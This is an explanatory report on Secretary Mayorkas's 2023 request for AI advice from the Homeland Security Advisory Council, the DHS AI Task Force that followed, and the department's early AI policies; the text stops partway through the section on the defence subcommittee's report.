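# Secretary Mayorkas's 2023 request for advice on artificial intelligence from the Homeland Security Advisory Council

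## The advisory council and the department's earlier work on AI

On 27 March 2023 Alejandro Mayorkas, then the US Secretary of Homeland Security, asked the Homeland Security Advisory Council (HSAC), a panel of outside advisers, to help develop his department's strategy for artificial intelligence (AI). The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) is responsible for border security, immigration, transport security, disaster response and civilian cybersecurity. The council was to work through two subcommittees, one on how DHS should use AI in its own work and the other on how it should defend against adversaries who use it. Less than four weeks later Mayorkas also created an AI Task Force of DHS officials, which was to review the council's advice and carry it out where appropriate.

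The council's advice cannot bind the department. Its potential contribution in 2023 depended on how the council works and what DHS had already written about AI.

### Origins and powers

By 2023 the council had for twenty years been outside the Executive Office of the President, the offices that serve the President directly. Some encyclopedia pages mistakenly place it there, possibly because of how it began. In October 2001 President George W. Bush set up an Office of Homeland Security within the Executive Office through *Executive Order 13228* (2001). On 19 March 2002 he added a President's Homeland Security Advisory Council through *Executive Order 13260* (2002). He could appoint up to 21 members from business, universities, state and local government and other fields. They advised him, through his homeland security assistant, on a national strategy against terrorist attack. According to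 Nextgov's *Homeland security group formed* (2002), they were to work closely with Tom Ridge, the director of the new office.

After Congress created DHS, Bush moved the arrangement out of the White House. In the White House's *Executive Order 13286* (2003), signed on 28 February, he replaced the assistant with the Secretary of Homeland Security and revoked the 2002 order, effective 31 March 2003. The present council dates from April 2003. It operates under the Homeland Security Act of 2002 and a charter that lapses after two years unless the department renews it.

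Shortly before the AI request, DHS renewed the council's charter for the period from 11 March 2023 to 11 March 2025. The renewal notice in the Federal Register, *Homeland Security Advisory Council* (2023), described the council as a "discretionary committee", which is a legal term. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* explains that a statute or presidential directive can require an agency to have a committee, while a discretionary committee exists because the agency wants outside advice or because Congress has authorized one without requiring it.

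DHS's *HSAC Charter* of February 2009 describes the council's duties as "solely advisory in nature". The council gives advice when the Secretary asks for it, and the Secretary appoints its members and can remove them at will. A DHS employee, the Designated Federal Officer, calls or approves each meeting, approves the agenda, attends, and can adjourn the meeting if the public interest requires it. DHS also supplied the council's money and staff, estimated in 2009 at $1.5 million a year and eight full-time posts.

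The council, which the department calls "organizationally independent", has only limited independence. Members decide what to recommend, but the Secretary chooses the members and what they study, and his staff control the calendar. The 2009 charter's limit of 21 appointed members had evidently gone by early 2021, when more than 30 people sat on the council. DHS amended the charter again in December 2022, changing the number of chairs, the length of terms and provisions on the diversity of the membership (Federal Register, 2022). None of these changes gave the council any authority over the department.

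### The council Mayorkas rebuilt

In a letter of 26 March 2021, less than two months into the job, Mayorkas (2021) told the council's members that he had ended their terms that day "in the service of an orderly transition to a new model". HSToday's *Mayorkas Lets Go of Most of HSAC* reports that 32 people lost their seats. Three stayed: the chairman William Bratton, a former New York City police commissioner; the vice chair Karen Tandy, a former head of the Drug Enforcement Administration; and the chair emeritus William Webster, who had led both the FBI and the CIA.

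CBS News' *DHS Secretary Mayorkas guts Homeland Security Advisory Council* reported complaints about the dismissals. Chad Wolf, an acting secretary under President Trump, objected that Mayorkas had stopped important work. The members' last project was evaluating Chinese influence on American universities. John Katko, the senior Republican on the House Homeland Security Committee, took the dismissals as a sign that the administration did not want bipartisan advice. A DHS spokesperson answered that the new council would also be bipartisan, and more representative of the country. Neither Wolf nor Katko disputed that a Secretary may dismiss members, and Katko said outright that they serve at the Secretary's pleasure.

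Mayorkas had promised a new council "in the next few weeks", but almost a year passed before he named 33 new members on 17 March 2022. They included Jamie Gorelick, a deputy attorney general in the Clinton administration, who became co-chair alongside Bratton. WilmerHale's *Jamie Gorelick Appointed by DHS Secretary Mayorkas* (2022), an announcement by Gorelick's law firm, gave 21 March as the date of the first meeting. The charter still provided for a single chair until the December amendment.

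Corporate leaders were prominent among the new members, including the chief executives of General Motors, United Airlines, American Airlines, Bank of America and Oracle, according to Shepardson (2022), *U.S. taps GM, Oracle, airline CEOs for Homeland Security advisory panel*. Others came from energy, food and consumer products, venture capital, law enforcement and policy institutes, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Announces New Homeland Security Council Members; Alejandro Mayorkas Quoted*. From the start, the department wanted them to help it define its strategic vision, prepare for changing threats and "harness technology and innovation to modernize the programs it administers".

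### How a tasking works

A tasking is a written request from the Secretary that the council study a specific question and report by a deadline. Mayorkas gave the new council its first two taskings on 18 May 2022, one on disinformation and one on DHS's service to the public. The procedure is clearer in the round he began that October, because all four subcommittees followed the same timetable.

On 16 October 2022 Mayorkas directed the council to set up subcommittees on supply chain security, intelligence and information sharing, transparency and open government, and a "Homeland Security Technology and Innovation Network", meaning closer ties between DHS and private technology developers. DHS published the taskings, with the questions for each group, in the Federal Register on 4 November as *Homeland Security Advisory Council* (2022). The innovation subcommittee, for instance, was to find out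 how companies deal with the department's research and purchasing programmes and which legal and contracting barriers they faced. The supply chain and innovation groups had to cover a list of topics in their assessments but could add others.

DHS stated that the notice was "not a solicitation for membership". Under the 2009 charter, the Secretary appoints a subcommittee's members, and the council's executive director picks the subcommittee's leaders from the council's members after consulting the council's chair.

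The subcommittee then does its research and drafts a report with findings and recommendations. The full council deliberates and votes on the draft in a public meeting, and the report goes to the Secretary only after the vote. For the May taskings, DHS wrote in the Federal Register's *Homeland Security Advisory Council New Projects* (2022) that the Secretary would receive each report "for his review and acceptance". Because the council only advises, the Secretary does not have to carry out a report's recommendations even if he accepts the report.

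The October groups had until March 2023 to finish their reports. In February, DHS announced in the Federal Register (2023) that an open meeting on 16 March would vote on all four, five months after the request. DHS's *Homeland Security Advisory Council Supply Chain Security Subcommittee final report* (2023) has the same date as the meeting. On 27 March, Mayorkas issued the next memo, which called for six more subcommittees, two of them on AI.

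### What the law opens to the public

Going through the full council serves a legal purpose. The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), the US law on outside advisory panels, requires such a panel to have a charter, a balanced membership and, with exceptions, open meetings. The agency must publish a notice before a meeting. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (*41 C.F.R. Subpart D*), the notice must give the time, place and purpose, summarize the agenda, and state whether any part will be closed and why. A separate law, the Government in the Sunshine Act, sets the permitted reasons for closing a meeting. For the council's meeting of 6 December 2022, DHS first announced a public session and then closed the part from 3:25 to 4 p.m. in a Federal Register notice, *Homeland Security Advisory Council; Meetings* (2022).

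These requirements generally apply only to the full council. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *What policies govern the use of subcommittees?*, they do not apply to a subcommittee that reports to a parent committee and not directly to a federal officer or agency, although an agency may choose to apply them. The General Services Administration, which writes the rules under FACA, explained in the Federal Register's *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2001) that it does not read the Act as defining such a subcommittee as an "advisory committee", so it saw no legal basis for imposing the Act's requirements on one.

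As an exception, a subcommittee must follow all the openness rules if it makes recommendations directly to a federal officer or agency, or if the parent committee will adopt its recommendations "without further deliberations". The HSAC therefore has to discuss a subcommittee's report, not just vote on it, before adopting it. The 2009 charter also requires this, since it bars subcommittees from reporting to the government themselves and sends their advice to the council "for full deliberation and discussion". The wording is less clear about how thorough that discussion must be. Under these rules, the public can normally watch the council debate a finished report, but has no general right to attend the meetings in which a subcommittee hears experts and decides what to recommend.

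### What DHS already had on AI

The council had taken up AI before. The department's *Homeland Security Advisory Council* page lists, among past reports, an "Emerging Technologies Final Report on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning" dated November 2019. The same series covered biotechnology, 3D printing, unmanned aircraft and, in November 2020, quantum information science. The 2023 council had few members in common with the earlier one, because Mayorkas had kept only three of the members sitting in March 2021.

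The department also had a strategy of its own. On 3 December 2020 President Trump signed Executive Order 13960, "Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government", which set principles for federal agencies that use AI. DHS's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2020) bears the same date. In it DHS adopted the order's principles as a foundation and admitted that its existing AI systems operated without a "unified, enterprise-level strategic approach". It set itself five goals:

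1. assess the potential impact of AI on homeland security
2. invest in the department's AI capabilities
3. mitigate AI risks to the department and the country
4. develop an AI workforce
5. improve public trust and engagement

In his 2023 request, Mayorkas assigned DHS's own use of AI to one subcommittee and adversaries' use to another. DHS had already made this distinction in its 2020 vision statement, which paired the "responsible integration" of AI into the department's activities with "mitigating new risks posed by AI". The statement's introduction treats malicious use by other nations and by criminals as a separate problem from badly designed systems inside the department. DHS also named specific threats, including AI-enabled network intrusions, deepfakes (fabricated but realistic images, audio or video) and misinformation campaigns.

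The strategy covers adversaries' use of AI in much less detail than the department's own. Only one of its 22 objectives, Objective 3.9, deals wholly with adversaries. It says in two sentences that DHS will take a "strategic approach" to countering their use of AI, and will keep an up-to-date picture of their capabilities to inform the Secretary and act on it. The objective comes last under the third goal, after items on data guidance, the curation of datasets, internal governance and technical standards. For its own systems, DHS made more specific commitments. It undertook, for example, to monitor them for bias, to document the data used to train them and to publish information about new ones, with exceptions for some military, intelligence and law enforcement uses. It also planned an "AI Coordination and Advisory Council", which was unrelated to the HSAC. That body was to consist of the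 department's own experts and support the adoption of AI across DHS, so it more closely resembled the task force that Mayorkas created in April 2023.

The department's research arm, the Science and Technology Directorate, followed in 2021 with a plan for its own field, DHS's *S&T Artificial Intelligence & Machine Learning Strategic Plan*. According to Biometric Update's *DHS wants AI forces working more as a department-wide team*, the plan's three goals also covered both using AI and defending against it. Two DHS documents had therefore already made the distinction that Mayorkas used to divide his 2023 request, but defence did not get its own subcommittee until that year.

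DHS had done less to carry out the 2020 strategy. The strategy was to have an implementation plan, with roles, programmes and timelines for each part of the department, and the policy office was to report to the Secretary on progress every year. In February 2025 the department's inspector general reported that DHS had failed to develop and apply such a plan and had not met some of the strategy's goals, according to Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025). DHS officials agreed with the findings. The inspector general gave the department credit for much that it had done since 2023, but if DHS had not developed the plan by 2025, it cannot have had one in force in March 2023, when Mayorkas asked the council for help with an AI strategy. The department's existing strategy was then little more than two years old and not due for review until 2024.

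## Why Mayorkas asked, and what the March 2023 memo said

DHS summarized Mayorkas's memo of 27 March 2023 in a notice that appeared in the Federal Register on 4 April. Rebecca Kagan Sternhell, the council's Designated Federal Officer, had dated the notice 29 March. Because the notice is a summary, some of the wording may be the department's rather than Mayorkas's. Its entry on AI is a heading and two sentences.

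### The request as DHS summarized it

Mayorkas asked for recommendations in "four critical areas for the Department". The first was "Development of the Department's Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy", which he divided between two subcommittees. One was to study how DHS "can best use AI to advance critical missions", and the other how DHS should defend itself against the "nefarious use of AI in the control of an adversary".

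The other three subjects were homeland security grant programmes, immigration programmes used as alternatives to detention, and the department's workplaces and workforce skills. Workplaces and skills each got their own subcommittee, making six in total.

DHS had adopted an AI strategy in December 2020, although the heading could suggest that it had none. DHS did not mention that document in the notice, or say whether the council was to help revise or replace it. Mayorkas asked for "potential revisions" for the grant programmes and the workforce, and a "wholesale review" for the alternatives to detention, so in those cases the council at least knew that it was starting from something that already existed.

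DHS also left the main terms undefined. "Critical missions" could mean anything the department does, from screening cargo to disaster relief. An "adversary" could be a foreign government, a smuggling ring or a single hacker. But the wording does limit the defence subcommittee to AI "in the control of an adversary". Read literally, that excludes AI that causes harm by accident, such as a system that fails in a power grid nobody has attacked. The subcommittee on the department's own use could have considered accidents inside DHS, since a system that often fails would not be the "best use" of AI, but DHS did not assign accidents elsewhere to anyone.

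All six subcommittees had the same schedule. The notice gives the date of the council's public vote on their findings only as "mid-late Summer 2023", so the groups had roughly four to six months from the memo, including the time to appoint their members. The groups that Mayorkas requested in October 2022 had their vote after five months, so the AI subcommittees got about the usual time, though their subject was much newer.

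### What he told the Senate

In the notice, DHS gave no reason for the AI request, though it said the request on grant programmes was prompted by changes in threats over the previous 20 years. Mayorkas gave some of his reasons for the AI request when he testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee the day after he issued the memo (U.S. Senate, *Oversight of the Department of Homeland Security*, 2023).

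Senators were especially worried about fentanyl, a synthetic opioid that smugglers were bringing across the southern border. According to MeriTalk's *DHS Looks to AI to Fight U.S. Opioid Battle*, Mayorkas told them that DHS was exploring AI as a "force multiplier" for Border Patrol agents, which could do some of the "more mundane tasks" and free agents for other work. He was also asking Congress for hundreds of millions of dollars, partly for equipment that inspects vehicles and cargo without opening them. He called the equipment DHS already had "extraordinarily effective" but did not say the same of AI.

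Mayorkas also said that AI could be a weapon "in the wrong hands". Nextgov's *'New Threats' to National Security Are Created by Emerging Tech* (2023) quotes him as adding that "we have to build the defenses that are ready to secure the homeland". Neither outlet quotes him giving an example of an attack he expected. He was more specific about drones, which he said people could use to carry out attacks, disrupt airports and smuggle drugs.

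The testimony therefore had the same two parts as the request. Mayorkas also told the senators that he had turned to the council. MeriTalk paraphrased him as wanting its advice and "different perspectives" on AI's challenges and security concerns. That description fits the defence subcommittee better than the one on the department's own use, although the two have equal weight in the notice.

### The speech of 21 April

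Mayorkas explained his reasons more fully on 21 April, in a speech at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign policy institute. The transcript is titled *Tackling an Evolving Threat Landscape* (2023).

Mayorkas began by saying that he had asked a generative AI model, a system that produces text on request, to describe in one sentence how threats to the homeland had changed in twenty years. The answer, which came within seconds, was that a focus on counterterrorism had given way to a wider set of challenges, including cyberattacks, domestic extremism and the COVID-19 pandemic. He thought this was a straightforward answer to an important question, and then told his audience that the change was about to accelerate.

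One reason was how fast chatbots had spread. He said that about six months earlier, only a few people in Silicon Valley and the universities had used them, and now about 100 million people used them every month. AI was entering people's lives in an "uncharted and basically unmanaged fashion". He wanted to know what growth on this scale would mean for the country's safety over the next twenty years.

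He was also "greatly concerned for its capacity for error and its impact on our humanity", and alert to the harm AI could do "in the hands of an adversary", a phrase very close to the one DHS had used for the defence subcommittee. But he said he was fascinated by its promise of "new advances and discoveries", and predicted that it would both "drastically alter the threat landscape" and give the department better tools to deal with that change.

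Mayorkas then said he had recently asked the HSAC, whose co-chair Jamie Gorelick was in the audience, to study "the intersection of AI and homeland security". Its findings were to "help guide our use of it and defense against it". He said the pace of change "requires that we also act today" before announcing the AI Task Force.

The best evidence for why he wanted this guidance from outsiders comes from the discussion after the speech, which the CBS journalist Margaret Brennan chaired. She reminded him of his March testimony about border agents and asked whether he had any measure of success yet, or whether these were "just tabletop exercises". He answered that DHS was at a "nascent stage of really deploying AI". He replaced the word "mundane" with "daily critical work", and said that relieving agents of such work was only one use among many. DHS would have to talk to experts "in this room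 and elsewhere", he said, to decide how broad the task force's work should be. "We shouldn't do it unilaterally," he added. He was talking about the task force, but the argument applies at least as well to a panel of outside advisers. In the speech itself, he had called partnership the department's "overarching strategy".

The discussion also suggests whom he counted as an adversary. He named four hostile states: China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. He agreed when Brennan described the cartels that traffic people as the adversary, and he spoke of the damage that a 22-year-old in pyjamas could do from a family basement on the other side of the world. None of these remarks was about AI, so they show how broadly he thought of adversaries in general, but not what he told the council to study.

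Other explanations for the request are inferences. One is that Mayorkas wanted to replace a strategy that DHS had never properly carried out. He may have known of the problem, but he did not mention the 2020 strategy in his speech, and the inspector general's criticism of it came almost two years later. The idea that the request was part of a general effort to update the department at its twentieth anniversary has somewhat more support. Mayorkas built the speech around a comparison with March 2003. The day before, DHS had published its third Quadrennial Homeland Security Review, which restated its missions and added one, combating crimes of exploitation. The other subjects in the March memo fit this pattern: grants designed for older threats, programmes to "modernize", and the "workplace of the future". But Mayorkas never said that this was why he had included AI.

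### The question he declined

During the same discussion Alan Raul, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, asked whether the task force or the department would consider the "metaphysical issues" raised by AI as well as the practical ones, and whether the meaning of AI for civilization was a homeland security issue at all. He mentioned an article by Henry Kissinger and Eric Schmidt on the difficulty of explaining what AI systems do, technologists who had said that they did not really know how the systems worked, and a letter in which Elon Musk and others had warned of a peril to civilization.

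Mayorkas replied that, given the department's to-do list, he would "leave the metaphysics to somebody else". He added, "I think we're going to be operational." He said he had not yet opened the latest issue of *The Economist*, which covered AI at length.

The answer suggests that he saw AI as a practical matter of tools and defences, and that he did not intend DHS to take up the larger warnings then in the news. It is harder to say what he meant about opacity, because Raul had combined the broad question of whether AI endangers civilization with the everyday one of whether an official can explain why a system flagged a particular traveller or container. Mayorkas had already addressed the everyday question in the speech, where he promised that the department's AI would be "clearly explainable to the people we serve" and that DHS would test it rigorously for bias. He made a similar commitment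 in September 2023, when he named the department's first Chief AI Officer and said that DHS had to use AI transparently and respect privacy, civil rights and civil liberties (DHS, 2023). So he probably meant to turn down only the question about civilization, and still wanted officials to be able to explain their systems.

Raul asked about the task force and the department, Mayorkas answered for them, and neither mentioned the council at that point. So the reply did not formally restrict what the two subcommittees could study, nor did the notice. An adviser who wanted to write about opacity could easily have covered it as part of using AI well. Danger to civilization would have been harder to fit in, because the request was about AI under an adversary's control, and people who fear AI on that scale often worry about systems nobody controls.

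### How open the request was

A later tasking shows how much more DHS could specify when it chose to. On 14 November 2023 Mayorkas asked the council for recommendations on combating online child sexual exploitation and abuse. In DHS's *Establishment of Homeland Security Advisory Council Subcommittee* (2023), the notice of that request, the department listed three assessments for a single subcommittee:

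1. how DHS could streamline its internal operations and coordinate its components with foreign partners, technology companies and non-governmental organizations
2. what technology companies should do to identify, report and prevent abuse, including a review of the legal authorities DHS could use and of the barriers that kept companies from giving police usable information
3. where public awareness, industry engagement and community involvement were strong or weak, with recommendations for companies to work together on raising awareness

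DHS described each AI subcommittee's task in one clause. A request that followed the November pattern might have asked which legal powers DHS had over AI developers, which of its agencies should try AI first, or what stopped companies from reporting misuse of their systems to the government. In the March notice, DHS left these questions to the subcommittees. They had more freedom as a result, but Mayorkas had given the council few criteria for judging a finished report. For example, a report on AI-enabled cyberattacks and one on AI-generated disinformation could both have answered the defence question, with hardly any overlap.

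The comparison is limited because it is between two summaries. The March memo may have contained details that DHS left out of its notice, which had to cover six subcommittees. The notice's entries on grants and the workforce are also brief, although the grants entry names one specific item for review, the method for calculating risk.

The difference is probably due partly to the subjects. By 2023 DHS knew a good deal about online child abuse. In his April speech Mayorkas cited more than 32 million reports to the national clearing house in 2022, corresponding to over 88 million images and videos, an increase of roughly 75 per cent in five years. He had no comparable figures for attacks that used AI or for results from the department's own AI systems. An official without such figures may reasonably ask an open question, because a detailed list could leave out whatever turns out to matter most.

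DHS was also more exact about timing in its November memo. It wanted a full report from the council by April 2024, about five months later. In March it had given only "Mid-late Summer 2023," and that was for the council's public vote on the subcommittees' findings, not for a report from the council.

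## The AI Task Force of April 2023

Mayorkas signed another memo on AI, "Establishment of a DHS Artificial Intelligence Task Force", on 20 April 2023, while the council's two subcommittees still had months of work ahead. He announced the task force the next day in his speech at the Council on Foreign Relations. Its purpose was to "advance specific mission applications of AI", according to *DHS AI Task Force (AITF)*, a profile by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology. The task force's officials had four named problems to start on, which were narrower than the two questions the council was studying.

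### Leaders and deadlines

Mayorkas addressed the memo to Dimitri Kusnezov, the under secretary in charge of the Science and Technology Directorate, which ran the department's research. Kusnezov was to lead the task force with Eric Hysen, the department's chief information officer. HSToday describes Kusnezov as a physicist who had worked on AI at the Department of Energy and in universities, and had been chief scientist of the National Nuclear Security Administration.

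The task force was to exist for one year, with a possible extension, according to FEDagent's *DHS Launches Artificial Intelligence Task Force, New Efforts on China Security*. DHS evidently planned to keep it longer. The department's budget request for fiscal 2025, which began in October 2024, sought money to support the task force's charter, among other AI work, in a passage quoted by the Future of Life Institute.

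Accounts of the first deadline differ. FEDagent reports that Mayorkas wanted a "concept of operations", a plan with milestones for the four assignments, within 45 days (by 4 June), and a progress report every 60 days after that. Edwards (2023), in *Alejandro Mayorkas Launches New DHS AI Task Force & 90-Day Departmentwide Sprint*, gives 60 days (19 June) for both the plan and a progress report. Government Executive's *The Homeland Security Department Announces Its First-Ever AI Task Force* (2023) and Kasperowicz (2023), writing for Fox News, also give 60 days for the plan. The 45-day deadline is somewhat more likely, because a reporter could easily have merged the two intervals, and FEDagent is unlikely to have arrived at 45 days by mistake. Either date fell before the council's vote, which DHS expected in mid to late summer.

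### The four assignments

Three of the assignments were to apply AI to work DHS already did, and the fourth was to assess AI's effect on the security of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and pipelines. The best public account of how AI was being used in these areas is *Testimony of Eric Hysen* (2023), which Hysen submitted for a House hearing on 14 September, almost five months after the memo.

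**Trade.** The task force was to use AI to screen cargo, identify imports made with forced labour and manage supply chain risk. DHS was installing more scanners for vehicles and containers. Hysen wrote that if officers had to look at every image, trade would slow dramatically or DHS would have to hire on a huge scale. AI models were to review the images for anomalies first, so that officers could concentrate on the riskier shipments. Hysen described both this review and the detection of forced labour in the future tense, and did not explain how a model would recognize goods made with forced labour.

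**Fentanyl.** AI was to help DHS detect fentanyl shipments, intercept the precursor chemicals used to make the drug, and find the most important points in traffickers' networks. Hysen gave an example from the San Ysidro crossing in San Diego, where more than 40,000 passenger vehicles enter the country each day and an officer has less than a minute to assess each one. In less than 1.4 seconds, a machine learning model alerted an officer to a suspicious pattern in one car's crossing history, and the officer sent the car for a fuller inspection. Officers found more than 75 kilograms of drugs in its rear panels and petrol tank. Hysen said at the hearing that nearly 60 kilograms of this was fentanyl.

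He testified that alerts from such models had led to 240 seizures so far that year. He did not say how many alerts had led to no seizure, or how many of the 240 loads officers would have found anyway, so the figure shows that the models were useful but not how accurate they were.

The task force was to apply AI to digital forensics, the examination of seized devices and online material, to find victims of child sexual abuse and arrest offenders. Hysen cited Operation Renewed Hope, which DHS investigators had completed that summer. It identified 311 previously unknown victims and led to several rescues from active abuse. Investigators used AI to enhance old images, which gave them new leads in cold cases. Hysen also credited the agents and their U.S. and foreign partners. He did not say how many of the 311 identifications had depended on AI.

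The task force was to work with government, industry and universities to assess how AI would affect DHS's ability to keep critical infrastructure secure. Kusnezov was already concerned about this, and Defense One's *DHS Is Trying to Predict How AI Will Be Used for Harm* (2023) reports his warning that building AI into infrastructure would open new and poorly understood weaknesses. The assignment did not mention adversaries, so it could arguably cover accidental failures, which fell outside the council's question about defence.

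Hysen described this assignment differently at a September hearing of the House Oversight Committee, published as *How Are Federal Agencies Harnessing Artificial Intelligence?* (2024). When Representative Nick Langworthy asked him about cyberattacks on critical systems, he said that Mayorkas had charged the task force with "looking at the use of AI to secure critical infrastructure". He added that DHS was working out how to help infrastructure operators protect their own AI systems. The original assignment was to find out how AI both helps and harms security, but the quoted phrase covers only how it helps.

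On the day he announced the task force, Mayorkas also ordered a separate 90-day review of threats from China, which, like the task force, covered infrastructure and the fentanyl trade, according to SC Magazine's *DHS announces AI task force, security sprint on China-related threats*. Hysen, who co-chaired the task force, did not credit it with the drug seizures or the child abuse investigation. Those were the work of two DHS agencies with their own AI tools, so they are poor evidence of what the task force achieved.

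### Officials and outside advisers

The memo also told the task force to review the council's findings on AI and implement them "where appropriate," Security Magazine reports. This settled only who would review the advice first and act on the acceptable parts. It did not require the officials to carry out everything the council recommended, though FEDagent makes it sound as if it did by leaving out "where appropriate."

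This gave the two groups different kinds of work. The council's members could draw on experience outside the government. The task force's co-chairs had authority over DHS staff and systems but also had departments to run. The task force reported to Mayorkas and, as a group made up of federal officials, did not have to follow FACA's rules on open meetings, which applied to the council.

The task force overlapped with the subcommittees more on the department's own use of AI than on defence. Mayorkas had already partly answered the question he put to one subcommittee, how DHS "can best use AI", by naming cargo, fentanyl and child abuse as areas for the task force. Only the task force's infrastructure assignment dealt with adversaries' use of AI. Some early reports missed this emphasis on the department's own use. Government Executive described a group "focused solely on combating negative repercussions"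 of AI, though most of its article was about the uses that DHS had planned.

Because Mayorkas did not wait for the council's advice, the council could not influence the choice of assignments, and it could hardly influence the first plan unless its members talked to the officials drafting it. Its advice could still make a difference later. If the council voted in August, the task force would have about eight months of its first year left, and the regular progress reports would give the co-chairs chances to change course. By then, though, the co-chairs would already have made some choices on the matters the recommendations covered.

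### Lofgren and Mace

Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, welcomed the task force on the day Mayorkas announced it, before it had done any work. In the committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Statement on DHS Establishment of AI Task Force* (2023), she called it a "positive step forward" in reducing the risks of AI while using it for security. She said her committee had already advanced legislation on using AI against human trafficking, the opioid epidemic and cyber threats, subjects close to the task force's own.

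Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, was more critical. She chaired the House Oversight Committee's subcommittee on cybersecurity, information technology and government innovation. In a letter to Mayorkas on 15 May, she wrote that she wanted the task force to succeed, but she raised two objections (House Oversight Committee, 2023).

One of her objections was that the task force seemed to pay no attention to border security. Mayorkas's memo set four tasks without using the terms "illegal immigration", "irregular migration", "border patrol agents" or "border security", although by her count more than 2.76 million people had crossed the southwestern border illegally in fiscal 2022. She suggested that he direct the task force to work on the southern border too.

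Mace was right about the wording, and Kasperowicz had noticed on the first day that DHS offered few specific ideas for that border. But screening cargo and detecting fentanyl are border work, and the Washington Examiner headlined its 2023 article *Mayorkas deploys artificial intelligence to assist with border security*. Mayorkas had left out the land between the official crossings, where the Border Patrol operates, and the people who cross there. The omission is odd, because the day after he signed the memo he told the Council on Foreign Relations audience that taking routine work off Border Patrol agents was "a very pivotal use" of AI.

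Mace's other objection was that the task force would add to an "already fragmented approach" to AI across the government. She listed three other initiatives:

- the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles for protecting the public from harmful automated systems
- a report on AI policy planned by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department
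- a pending executive order to keep American investment in AI and other technologies out of China

She wanted a single approach that would complement the AI Risk Management Framework, the guidance on handling AI risks that Congress had ordered the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write.

This is the weaker objection, at least as a complaint about DHS. A set of principles, a study and a limit on investment are different things, and none of them conflicts with using AI to find fentanyl. Mace showed that the initiatives were numerous, but not that they conflicted. Her complaint about the lack of central direction was stronger. At the September hearing, she pointed out that the White House budget office was more than two years late with the guidance it owed agencies on buying and using AI. That delay also helps explain why a department might act on its own.

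Mace asked for a staff briefing by 25 May. DHS does not seem to have published any written reply. Hysen came closest to a public answer on 14 September, when he testified before her subcommittee. Besides the models at San Ysidro, he described more than 200 mobile surveillance towers that the Border Patrol had set up along the southwestern border. Software in the towers picks out possible threats from camera images and shows them to agents, who decide what to do. This lets more agents work in the field. On fragmentation, Hysen wrote that DHS was moving "in lockstep with the rest of the Executive Branch" and was working to implement the NIST framework that Mace had cited.

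DHS did use AI on the part of the border that concerned Mace, but Hysen did not say that the task force had taken it up, and Mace did not ask. She used her five minutes to question Arati Prabhakar, the president's science adviser, before the members left to vote.

Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican with a background in law enforcement, asked Hysen about AI at the border. He feared that it would dull officers' instincts, just as satellite navigation had left most people unable to read a map. Hysen acknowledged the risk but said that AI only supported officers' decisions and that officers remained responsible for them. He added that officers themselves would say paperwork was what dulled their focus.

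### What it had produced by September

The task force's clearest results by then were rules for the department's own use of AI. On 14 September, the day of the hearing, DHS announced two policies the task force had developed, according to The Hill's *DHS unveils new guidelines on AI use*.

Mayorkas had signed the more general one, Policy Statement 139-06, in August. It covers how DHS agencies buy and use AI, and its principles follow President Trump's executive order of December 2020, as the department's 2020 strategy had done. Nextgov's *DHS creates new chief of AI and unveils safety policies* (2023) reports that DHS may not let AI make decisions based on the "inappropriate consideration" of characteristics such as race, gender and ethnicity, or use it for "improper systemic, indiscriminate or large-scale monitoring" of individuals. How much these rules restrict DHS depends on what counts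 as inappropriate or improper. The task force was not solely responsible for the policy, since Congress had required one in the defence authorization act for fiscal 2023.

The other policy, Directive 026-11, covers face recognition and face capture, which means taking facial images for such systems. It allows both for specific missions but requires periodic testing, and it forbids DHS to use face recognition to track people unlawfully. DHS issued the directive shortly before Hysen testified. He had written in his testimony that it would come "in the near future", but at the hearing he said it had come out that week.

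Hysen also told the subcommittee that Mayorkas had appointed him the department's first Chief AI Officer that day. He was to promote the use of AI, keep it safe and advise the Secretary on it. He remained chief information officer and co-chair of the task force. By early November he was spending about half his time on AI, according to Federal News Network's *DHS to lean further into AI with generative pilots* (2023). According to Biometric Update's *DHS's compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says*, the inspector general faulted DHS over its 2020 strategy in the 2025 audit but counted the task force and the new post among the department's advances.

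In September, the task force was still planning its work on generative AI. Hysen wrote that DHS would run pilots under the task force to help employees understand the department's policies, research complex topics and write first drafts of some routine documents. His office would supervise the pilots closely and consult the department's oversight offices. In early November he still would not give details, and told Federal News Network that DHS was "still finalizing our exact policies", which would cover staff training, what information employees could enter and human review of the results. About a year later, DHS announced that it had successfully tested three generative AI pilots, according to FedScoop's *DHS touts AI work and pilots a year after executive order*.

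## The two subcommittees, their members and their reports

DHS arranged for the council to consider the two AI reports separately. The report on defence went to a closed meeting in late August 2023, and the report on the department's own use of AI went to an open meeting in September. By then the task force had written rules for the department. Far less is known about the council's advice on defence because that meeting was closed.

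### Who wrote the reports

The chairs and members of the two AI subcommittees cannot be identified from the notices of these meetings or from press coverage of the September vote. In the August notice, DHS mentioned only "Subcommittee Leadership".

The full council's membership is a poor guide to who served on the subcommittees. Both chairs probably sat on the council, as the 2009 charter required, but that leaves more than 30 other members who could have served. Some of them had an obvious commercial interest. For example, Oracle's chief executive joined the council in 2022, and the company sells cloud computing and AI services to governments. That does not show that the chief executive worked on either AI report.

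Lists that mix members from different administrations are even less reliable. Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests heavily in AI companies, was not on the council that voted in 2023. He joined in June 2025, as Edwards reported in *DHS Unveils New Homeland Security Advisory Council Members* (2025).

The missing names make the advice harder to judge, because readers can't tell whether a proposal for a central AI office comes from people who have run such offices or from executives whose companies might sell to one.

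### The defence report and the closed meeting

In March, DHS had asked the defence subcommittee how the department should defend against AI controlled by an adversary. DHS's *Meeting; Homeland Security Advisory Council* (2023), a notice dated 9 August, restated the task. The subcommittee was to assess how "adversarial forces" could use AI systems, and then recommend research and development strategies and "defense initiatives" against such use.

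This version is more demanding because it calls for an account of the threat as well as advice on defences. It also mentions research, which the March summary did not. DHS still asked only about "malevolent and adversarial" uses of AI, so harm from accidents remained outside the task. The subcommittee had a draft ready for the council by August, so DHS was probably describing work already done rather than giving new instructions.

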